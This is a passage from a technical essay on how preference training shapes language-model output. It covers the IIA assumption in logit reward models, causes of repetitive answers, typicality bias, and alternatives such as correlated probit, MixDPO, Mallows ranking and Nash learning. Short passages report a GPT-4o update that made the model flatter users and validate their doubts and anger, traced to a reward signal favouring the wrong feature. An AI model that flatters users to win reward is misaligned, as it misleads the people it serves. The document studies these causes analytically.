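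The first result is partly due to selecting answers of similar quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29, even though the model's errors are the same size. So the drop doesn't show that reward models have a special problem with equally good answers. But when several answers are equally good, the reward model's errors decide which one a policy favours.

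The disagreement among raters matters more for IIA. The error comes from combining raters who want different things, near-duplicate answers, and a logit model fitted to choice sets of three or more. *Artificial Hivemind* gives evidence of the first two in realistic conditions, but it doesn't show that any developer combined them with the third.

### How much of the sameness is real?

Two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a language and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared the original figures with a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. They used answers from 43 of the models, which the original researchers had shared with them. One version of the test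 grouped the answers by their embeddings, and another used a language model to label the idea in each.

The median similarity between different ideas was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs of different ideas exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but pairs of answers still exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs of different ideas. Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

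The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 newer models and had a language model label the metaphors. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, though some answers offered several metaphors. In the answers from the original 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers are still very repetitive, but they have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

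Nobody knows whether people would do better. Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, and a group of human writers might also use it repeatedly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that most of them came from language models, so they didn't use the answers as a baseline.

Even if the models overuse the river metaphor, IIA is an unlikely cause, because it works against the common answer in choice sets of three or more. Suppose judges choose from sets of four metaphors drawn from the 15 newer models, with rivers treated as one kind of message and all other metaphors as the other. At a river share of 80.5%, the threshold formula for sets of four gives about 67%, so the logit model scores a river below the alternatives unless more than about two thirds of judges want one.

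Hard training on such scores could also produce repetitive output, but the policy would then repeat something that the base policy rarely wrote, whereas the tested models repeated a familiar phrase. Methods that use the policy's own probabilities as scores are an exception, since they can favour whichever kind of message has the most wordings. None of these studies reports that the tested models learned that way.

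### The same model before and after preference training

Researchers can find which training stage reduces variety only by comparing several versions of one model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes an early comparison of this kind, in which Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts.

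Karouzos and colleagues then followed the training of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers release a copy after each stage. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested moral questions, with 16 outputs for every prompt. They mainly measured the average distance between the embeddings of those outputs. One line of models, Think, learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Another, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of examples. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

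| Model line | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. SFT trains the model to imitate sample answers and involves no choices, so IIA can't operate there. The final stage used automatically checked rewards. Only DPO fits the logit model to preferences, and it accounts for 23 of the 66 points Instruct lost and almost none of Think's net loss.

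Even those 23 points don't measure the effect of IIA. Olmo 3's developers used pairs for DPO, and the reversal found with larger choice sets can't occur with pairs. The preferences in those pairs may favour a narrower range of answers, and DPO can concentrate the policy on high-scoring answers under any choice formula.

Some of the lost variety also came from poor outputs. On a set of Python problems, only 38% of the drop in variety remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions, because the base model's variety came largely from mistakes. On a test of instruction following, 83% of the drop remained. In creative writing, the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on that task but won only about half of its comparisons,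 so it may have stayed varied because it had learned little about writing stories.

Fortier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about timing with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, a model family built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and again took 50 answers to each. After SFT, the average similarity was above 0.7 for most prompts, and it rose only modestly in later stages. Because even different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7, passing that threshold means little by itself, and the small change in later stages is more informative.

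They then asked whether SFT creates the sameness or only brings it out. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics or used the usual metaphors for them. The model still developed a favourite metaphor for four of the five topics. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt the comparison, and it compared time to a river 48% of the time. It adopted such odd comparisons only when the training data included five to seven copies of the example.

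The favourites also appeared in base models, which have had no fine-tuning. These models produced varied metaphors when given a plain sentence to complete. But when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of completions, and the base version of Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models acquire these preferences in pretraining and that later training reveals and amplifies them. Their evidence covers one kind of task, and a base model may have learned how assistants talk from chatbot text in its training data.

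*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that SFT doesn't always reduce variety. Depending on the model and dataset, the output can be less or more varied than the target data, and fine-tuning can correct either problem. This fits the difference between Think and Instruct, whose fine-tuning data came from narrower and broader sources, respectively.

The timing doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Olmo 3's Instruct models learned from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had themselves been trained on human preferences. A model that imitates their answers may inherit habits that began with a reward model, as GPT-5.5 seems to have inherited its habit of mentioning goblins. An error due to IIA in one company's reward model could spread in the same way and would then look like an effect of SFT.

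### Annotators' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data. They argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They represent this typicality bias by adding a term to the score,

r(x) = u(x) + α ln π₀(x),

where u(x) is the message's real usefulness, π₀(x) is its probability under the base policy and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

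π*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(x)/β),

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1. Among equally useful messages, those that were already common then become more common still. For example, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, and odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair responding to the same prompt and having the same correctness rating. The answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

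These values can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers estimated α from log-probabilities per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole message. If they averaged over the tokens, an α of 0.57 is equivalent to 0.0057 for a message of 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, and odds of 2 to 1 become only 2.1 to 1. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7 and odds of about 100 to 1. The bias could still matter, because the probabilities of whole messages often differ by far more than a factor of two.

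Equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness. A clear, well-organised answer may be more probable and more helpful than a confusing one with the same facts. The estimate therefore combines preferences for familiar text and for good writing, and a developer would want to remove only the first.

Neither taste comes from IIA. HelpSteer's annotators rated answers individually, and researchers paired them afterwards, so no choice formula could have created the pattern. Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to describe reward learning but stress that the bias would remain with a perfect reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise notes that such effects persist as preference data grows.

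Typicality bias also affects near-duplicates differently from methods that use a policy's probabilities as scores. Suppose a base policy gives half of its output to an idea with one wording and half to an idea with 100 equally likely wordings. Typicality bias with an exponent of 1.5 would raise the first idea's share to 91%, because each wording of the second idea is rare. Inclusive learning, by contrast, would tend to favour the idea with more wordings.

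### What the prompting results imply

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke, a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as the output from a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not cause this gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers worked about as well or better. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage when asked for all possible answers and 78% with the original version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

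Even rewording the prompt can make the most common idea less frequent. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor" on 12 topics and 15 models. One alternative told the model to avoid what most language models would say. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and more answers became hard to classify. They didn't test whether the answers were as good.

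Released models can therefore still produce variety, although they don't by default. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixes at this stage, but they tested only one. They turned off the model's written reasoning, and the variety of final answers didn't change.

Separate scoring could also explain why asking for five jokes works, since a reward model can credit variety within a single message. But asking for five would probably help no matter why the single answers were repetitive, so the fact that it works doesn't identify the cause.

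### Can anyone attribute a deployed failure to IIA?

Neither OpenAI nor any of these research teams attributes a released model's behaviour to IIA. The direct evidence is still the Oppenheimer experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used one small reward model and simulated judges.

The best-supported explanations for repetitive output are fine-tuning data and preferences already present in the base model, because the sameness appears before the developer fits any choice model. Preference training increases it in some models but hardly at all in others. Annotators' tastes and the narrow target set by a weak KL penalty can both explain the increase. The developer's own explanation for the flattery and goblins is a reward signal that favoured the wrong feature. IIA could still add to any of these problems, but nobody has measured its contribution.

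Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to finding errors due to IIA in deployed models. An outsider would need to know how many messages each judge saw, which model wrote them, whether the developer converted rankings or single choices into pairs, and what formula connected choices with scores. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the goblins include none of these details. For InstructGPT, the company asked people to rank four to nine answers at a time, but that is weak evidence of its methods in 2025. Modern training also combines many reward signals, so even a known error in one of them might have little effect on the released model.

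The preference data for Olmo 3, an open model, are public, but they consist of pairs. Researchers could use them to detect a dependence on average win rates, but not the reversal that larger choice sets produce.

A developer with access to the original choice sets could tell the explanations apart. Removing near-duplicates from the sets and refitting the reward model should change the scores if IIA is responsible, but make little difference if judges simply like flattery or familiar text. New judges could also compare the two kinds of answer directly. If they prefer the kind with the lower score, the choice formula or the reward model is at fault. If they agree with the scores, the problem is what the judges were asked or what they like.

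| Case | Observed behaviour | Traced cause | Bearing on IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery; validation of doubts and anger | A reward from user ratings and other changes, by OpenAI's early assessment | Not needed; the primary reward is undisclosed |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins | The reward for the Nerdy personality, then spread through training data | Not needed; the reward overrated individual messages |
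| Length and formatting | Longer answers, more bold type | No single cause established | Possible if such answers were rare in the choice sets |
| Sameness within and across models | Within one model, average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of answer sets; between models, averages of 0.71 to 0.82 | Unknown; shared data is one possibility | With larger choice sets, IIA would work against the common answer |
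| Loss of variety in Olmo 3 | About two thirds of the base model's variety lost | Mostly SFT; also DPO in the Instruct line | Only DPO uses the logit model, and it used pairs |
| Preference for typical text | Higher ratings for more probable answers | Annotators' tastes, perhaps partly for better writing | None; annotators rated answers individually |

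## Can the assumption be dropped?

To drop IIA, a developer can replace the formula that connects scores with choices or stop giving each message a single score. Weighted maximum likelihood, ensembles and bounded rewards do neither, so a reward model that uses them can still use the logit formula.

If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, a new formula should at least predict that the detailed answer gets 40% of the choices whether it competes with one short answer or two. A logit model fitted to choices between the detailed answer and one short answer predicts that the detailed answer's share will fall to 25% when a second short answer is added.

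### Correlated tastes

The correlated probit model assumes that tastes are normally distributed and may be correlated, as described by a covariance matrix. Each message's score is its average value r(x).

If the two short answers share exactly the same taste, the set of three is effectively a choice between two. The scores that fit a 60:40 split put short answers ahead by √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.36 standard deviations of taste. The model then correctly predicts 40% for the detailed answer in both sets, which avoids the reversal that a logit model produces.

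The difficulty is learning the correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choices. In the simplest case, all items are equally popular on average. Every pair then splits 50:50 whatever the correlations are, so even unlimited pairwise data contain no information about them.

A set of three does contain that information. In the pet example, with equal scores, tastes of equal spread and a correlation of ρ between the tastes for "cat" and "feline", the share who pick "dog" from all three is

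P(dog) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

If 40% of people pick "dog", ρ must be about 0.62.

When the averages are unknown too, three items have four unknown quantities, after fixing the arbitrary zero point and scale. Pairs supply three numbers and best-of-three choices supply two more. The proof combines them through the identity

P(x over y over z) = P(y beats z) − P(y | {x, y, z}).

Everyone who prefers y to z either puts y first or puts x above y, and the second term removes those who put y first. The developer therefore needs choices from both pairs and triples, or complete rankings of three answers. Triples alone would not settle our example, because shares of 30%, 30% and 40% fit two models equally well: one in which the short answers appeal to the same taste and score higher, and one in which tastes are independent and the detailed answer scores higher.

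Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a similar result by Qin and colleagues about distinguishing kinds of judge. A 60:40 split between a short and a detailed answer could mean that 60% of people always want the short one, or that everybody picks it 60% of the time. Pooled pairwise choices cannot distinguish these populations, but adding a second short answer to the choice can, because the detailed answer then gets 40% in the first population and 25% in the second. Developers can also get around this limit by recording which judge made each choice, since a judge who compares all three pairs consistently has given a ranking.

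### How much data, and how much improvement?

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the averages and correlations for n items from about n² rankings of three items each, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that every method needs at least about n² rankings, because each pair of items has to appear in the data many times. A thousand messages form 499,500 pairs, and each set of three contains three pairs, so showing every pair even once takes at least 166,500 sets.

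Near-duplicates make the guarantee much weaker. The theorem assumes that every ordering of any three items has a probability of at least γ, and the number of rankings it requires grows as 1/γ²⁴. Few people would rank "dog" between "cat" and "feline". If "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of 0.8, each of the two orderings with "dog" in the middle has a probability of about 7%, which makes 1/γ²⁴ larger than 10²⁷. Real estimation probably needs far less data than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't cover exact copies.

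A language model also keeps writing new messages, so a reward model would have to predict correlations from the texts instead of estimating each one from repeated choices. This could reduce the data needed if similar pairs of texts have similar correlations, but the theorems don't address that possibility.

The researchers tested how well each model could predict which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. The logit model can't use the ranking, because it treats a person's tastes for different items as independent. In one synthetic population, where all items were equally popular but tastes were strongly correlated, a probit model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The logit model and a probit model fitted to pairs were both right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

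The advantage nearly disappeared with real choices. The researchers tried 16 combinations of dataset and item description, covering jokes, films and sushi. In 14, the median accuracies of the logit and the best-of-three probit were the same to the nearest percentage point. The probit scored 68% to the logit's 66% on one sushi dataset, and 61% to the logit's 62% on one set of films. Some items are more popular than others, and a model that captures this already predicts most of what can be predicted about a single pair. The probit's correlations still looked sensible (people who liked one *Kill Bill* film tended to like the other), and they changed which sushi belonged on a menu.

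The probit fitted to pairs did worse than the logit in all 16 cases, and in simulations it found correlations that didn't exist. The violation of IIA shows up only in choice sets larger than pairs, but a logit fitted to those sets can reverse the scores. A developer would therefore have to change both the data and the formula. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did not train a language model this way.

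### Mixed logit and MixDPO

Economists have another standard way to relax IIA, the mixed logit model. Suppose that a share w(k) of the population belongs to group k and that this group has its own scores r(x, k). The predicted share of choices is

P(x | S) = Σ w(k) exp(r(x, k)) / Σ exp(r(y, k)),

where the outer sum runs over groups and the inner sum over the messages in S. Each group satisfies Luce's condition, but the population as a whole need not. With one group that strongly prefers short answers and another that strongly prefers detailed ones, the model comes as close as we like to the right shares for our example. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any model in which people pick the option they value most.

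Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring part of this idea to language models. Their method modifies DPO so that a strength b, which varies from choice to choice, multiplies the gap between two scores:

P(x beats y) = average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(x) − r(y)))).

Training fits the distribution of b along with the policy. Because b is always positive, people in this model can differ in how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but they all prefer the same answer.

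Applied to larger sets, this formula can violate Luce's condition, but not in the way that near-duplicates require. In the pet example, every pair splits evenly, so all three scores must be equal. Each word then gets a third of the choices for every value of b, as in the logit model. In our example with short and detailed answers, a 60:40 split in pairs implies that the detailed answer gets between 25% and 27% in the set of three, whatever the distribution of b, when it should get 40%. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model disagreement about how strong a preference is, not about what makes an answer good.

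They trained two small models, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models with their versions before preference training. On PRISM, a dataset designed to capture people's differing values, Pythia's win rate was 51% with ordinary DPO, 60% when b followed a log-normal distribution and 62% when it followed a gamma distribution. But on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness, the gamma version lowered the win rate from 69% to 58% for Pythia and from 72% to 55% for Llama. The log-normal version made a statistically significant difference in only one of six comparisons, Pythia on PRISM.

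Ordinary DPO used a fixed strength of 0.1, so part of the improvement may come from finding a better average strength. MixDPO adds only 2% to 10% to the training time, and it may be useful where some judges feel more strongly than others. But it used only pairs, so these results are not evidence about the reversal in larger sets.

### Learning from ranked choices

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) keeps the larger choice sets. It uses DPO's implicit score in choice models of a judge's favourite answer or top few answers. One of its two models is the multinomial logit, which causes the reversal, so fitting it to near-duplicates repeats the original mistake when judges name only a favourite.

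Better data, such as each person's top two answers, can reduce the effect of IIA even if the model still assumes it by using the logit formula. In the set with two short answers and one detailed one, people who want a short answer put both short ones first, so the best-fitting scores favour short answers by ln 2, or 0.69. If people chose only their favourite, the scores would favour the detailed answer by 0.29. With four short answers and one detailed one, asking for the top two reduces the detailed answer's false lead from 0.98 to about 0.17.

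The other model, Mallows-RMJ, does abandon Luce's condition. It assumes one central ranking of all messages, from which judges depart at random. If d messages in the choice set S rank above x, then

P(x | S) = φᵈ / (1 + φ + … + φᴺ⁻¹),

where N is the size of the set and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much judges depart from the ranking. Suppose φ = 0.5 and x ranks just above y. The odds of x against y are 2 to 1, but they become 4 to 1 if a third message in the set ranks between the two.

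Only the third message's position in the ranking matters, so a paraphrase of y and an unrelated answer have the same effect if they occupy the same position. In our set of three, with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, the best-fitting central ranking puts the detailed answer first, so the reversal remains even though the formula violates IIA.

| Choice model, fitted to the 60:40 pair | Satisfies Luce's condition? | Predicted share for the detailed answer in the set of three |
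|---|---|---|
| Logit | yes | 25% |
| MixDPO's formula | no | 25–27% |
| Mallows-RMJ, short answers ranked first | no | 21% |
| Probit, short answers sharing one taste | no | 40% |

Tang and Feng ran the most realistic test of a new choice formula described here, trying their methods on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on top-two lists with Mallows-RMJ raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, to 53%, compared with 40% for DPO and 48% for the logit version trained on favourites. After adjustment for answer length, however, Mallows-RMJ scored 42% and the other two methods 41%. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, the Mallows version scored 37% and DPO 33%.

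These gains can't come from correcting the error due to IIA. A single reward model supplied all the rankings, so the data contained no groups of people who wanted different things. The experiment shows that ranked choices are practical for models of this size and can improve them. To test whether Mallows-RMJ helps with the IIA error, the experiment would have to be repeated with judges who disagree and with near-duplicates in the sets.

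### Comparing messages without scores

Every method so far gives each message one score. Pooled preferences sometimes don't fit any set of scores, as when majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, scores can match the majority preference on every pair only if there are no such cycles.

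Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two messages together and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. The chance that an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′ is then

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(x) π′(y) P(x beats y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of messages. Training looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. This policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, and it is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred answer.

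The method drops the logit formula and separate scoring, and it addresses the dependence on average win rates. In the earlier Paris example, romance beat art and food head to head, but a second answer about food pushed art's score above romance's. A preference model would still estimate that 60% of people prefer romance to art, however often food appears in the data, and the Nash policy would always write about romance. Munos and colleagues point out that the mix of answers in the data has no effect only if the preference model is perfect and has unlimited data. With limited data, the model will be less accurate about pairs it has rarely seen.

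Dropping the assumption doesn't help if the pairs are misleading. In the earlier example where each winner from a set of four counts as having beaten all three losers, concise answers beat informative ones in 56% of the resulting pairs, although 70% of judges want an informative answer. A preference model would reproduce this false majority, and the Nash policy would always write a concise answer.

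### A cycle and its copies

Procaccia and colleagues' case study of descriptions of Paris used a population whose preferences form a cycle. If its simulated judges follow their instructions perfectly, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food and 60% prefer food to romance. Any policy that always chooses the same topic therefore loses to some other policy.

The Nash policy avoids this by mixing the topics so that it wins exactly half the time against each one. In a cycle of three, each topic's probability is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. Measured from 50%, the margins are 20 points for romance over art, 20 for art over food and 10 for food over romance. The probabilities are therefore

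- romance: 20/50 = 40%
- art: 10/50 = 20%
- food: 20/50 = 40%.

Against an opponent that always writes about food, this policy wins 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of comparisons, and the result is the same for romance and art.

If we add an exact copy of the food answer, the two food answers can split food's 40% in any way, while romance stays at 40% and art at 20%. If people prefer the copy by 51% to 49%, it gets all of food's 40%. With a policy trained hard on Bradley–Terry scores, adding the copy would instead cause a switch from always writing about romance to always writing about art.

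Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. It goes back to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) lists "minimax winner" and "von Neumann winner" as other names for it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning produces a maximal lottery as long as people who are indifferent between two messages choose at random. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, maximal lotteries are independent of clones.

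The same paper proves a form of "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for these lotteries, but this is Arrow's condition adapted to probabilities. The Nash policy's output violates Luce's condition. When only romance and art are available, the policy always writes about romance, but when food is also available, the odds of romance against art fall to 2 to 1.

In the paper's experiments, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) had to name a favourite colour from a list of three. When preferences formed a cycle, a policy trained with a Nash method named each colour about a third of the time, whereas one trained with ordinary RLHF settled on a single colour. When a majority favoured blue, the Nash policy kept naming blue after a third colour was added to the list. This confirms the theory in a case where the output is one word.

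Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the base policy. The best version beat ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons. A version trained only against itself won 49%, and one trained only against the base policy won 15%, so the choice of opponent mattered. They caution that the experiment was not designed to show that one approach is better, because the RLHF policy used a reward model and the others used a preference model, and the two models may have differed in quality. A single AI judge also can't reproduce the disagreements that cause problems with IIA.

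### Cost, noise and lasting disagreement

A reward model can rank 16 answers by scoring each one once, while a preference model needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Training avoids most of these comparisons because Nash-MD compares each new answer with a single answer from an opponent policy. The opponent's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of those of the current policy and the base policy, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that drawing exact samples from such a mixture is hard in practice. Munos and colleagues use an approximation.

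An idealised version of Nash-MD provably converges to the equilibrium. After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. Practical training may need far fewer, but it uses a neural network and a limited number of samples, which the proof doesn't account for.

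Purely random noise in the judges' choices doesn't change the equilibrium, because it shrinks every majority's margin over 50% in the same proportion. If a fifth of all choices are coin flips, for example, the majorities of 70%, 70% and 60% in the Paris cycle shrink to 66%, 66% and 58%. A consistent bias, such as a tendency to pick the first answer, does change the equilibrium unless the developer randomises the order of the answers.

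Small samples are a bigger problem. If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, a sample of 100 judges has about a 38% chance of showing the opposite majority. If it does, and there are only these two answers and no KL penalty, the Nash policy will always give the answer most people like less. Munos and colleagues reply with a cyclic example in which the Nash policy changes gradually as the sizes of the groups of judges change, while a policy that maximises reward jumps from one answer to another. Their reply works for cycles but not for narrow majorities. A KL penalty would make the jump less abrupt in both methods.

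Nash learning doesn't prevent repetitive output when one answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the Nash policy writes more than one answer only if no such answer exists. In their example, three of four answers form a cycle, but the fourth wins 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons against them, so the policy always writes the fourth. In our original example, 60% of people want a short answer, and the policy never writes a detailed one for the minority.

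Liu and colleagues argue that one answer rarely beats all the others. If each judge ranks the answers by repeatedly applying Luce's rule, with scores that differ by no more than some fixed amount, the chance that such an answer exists approaches zero as the number of answers grows. But this model assumes that a judge's taste for one answer is independent of their taste for the others, and paraphrases violate that assumption. If the extra answers are paraphrases, a policy that mixes several of them may still offer the reader only one idea.

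Supporters of maximal lotteries can answer that if a policy must give everyone the same answer, the one that beats every alternative is a reasonable choice. Halpern and colleagues also bound how far a maximal lottery can fall short of the best average satisfaction in the worst case. Neither argument helps the 40% who wanted detail, who would benefit more from a policy that learns what each user wants. A choice model with correlated tastes could support such a policy, since a user's earlier choices would then help predict the next one.

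### Rewarding a set of answers

When a chatbot shows several drafts, a developer can serve both groups by rewarding the set as a whole. The reward could be the measure that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used to choose sushi menus, as long as it is computed from their correlated model. Adding up separate scores leads to repetitive drafts, even if each draft is scored better, and rewarding the set addresses this problem.

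To train a policy on such a reward, a developer could pay each draft for what it adds to the set. Suppose the reward is the share of people who get at least one draft of the kind they want, and the policy writes two drafts independently, each short with probability q. A short draft adds 0.6 if the other draft is detailed and nothing if the other is also short, so on average it adds 0.6(1 − q). A detailed draft adds 0.4q on average. The two are equal at q = 0.6, which is also the value that satisfies the most people. With k drafts, the condition becomes

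0.6(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.4qᵏ⁻¹.

For five drafts this gives q ≈ 0.525, and about 97% of people find a draft they want, compared with 60% if all five drafts are short.

Some diversity-aware reinforcement learning methods approximate this without evaluating whole sets. Sinha and colleagues divide an outcome's reward by how often the policy produces it. In our example, the resulting rewards are equal when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which again gives q = 0.6. Their method doesn't account for the number of drafts, so it would still give 0.6 when a user sees five. The grid experiment described earlier did not test this method on open-ended text.

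All these methods require a way to tell when two answers count as the same. A developer might measure the distance between their embeddings, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas often have similar embeddings. Rewarding distance also rewards nonsense, because nonsense is very different from a good answer. Rewarding the number of additional people satisfied avoids this problem, since nonsense satisfies nobody. But to estimate that number, a developer must know whether the same people like both answers, which requires rankings, larger choice sets or several choices from each judge. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had complete rankings for their sushi menus and did not apply the set reward to a language model.

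A set reward can also make a single answer worse. The best policy for two independent drafts writes short answers 60% of the time, so it satisfies only 52% of people who read just one draft, compared with 60% for a policy that always writes short answers.
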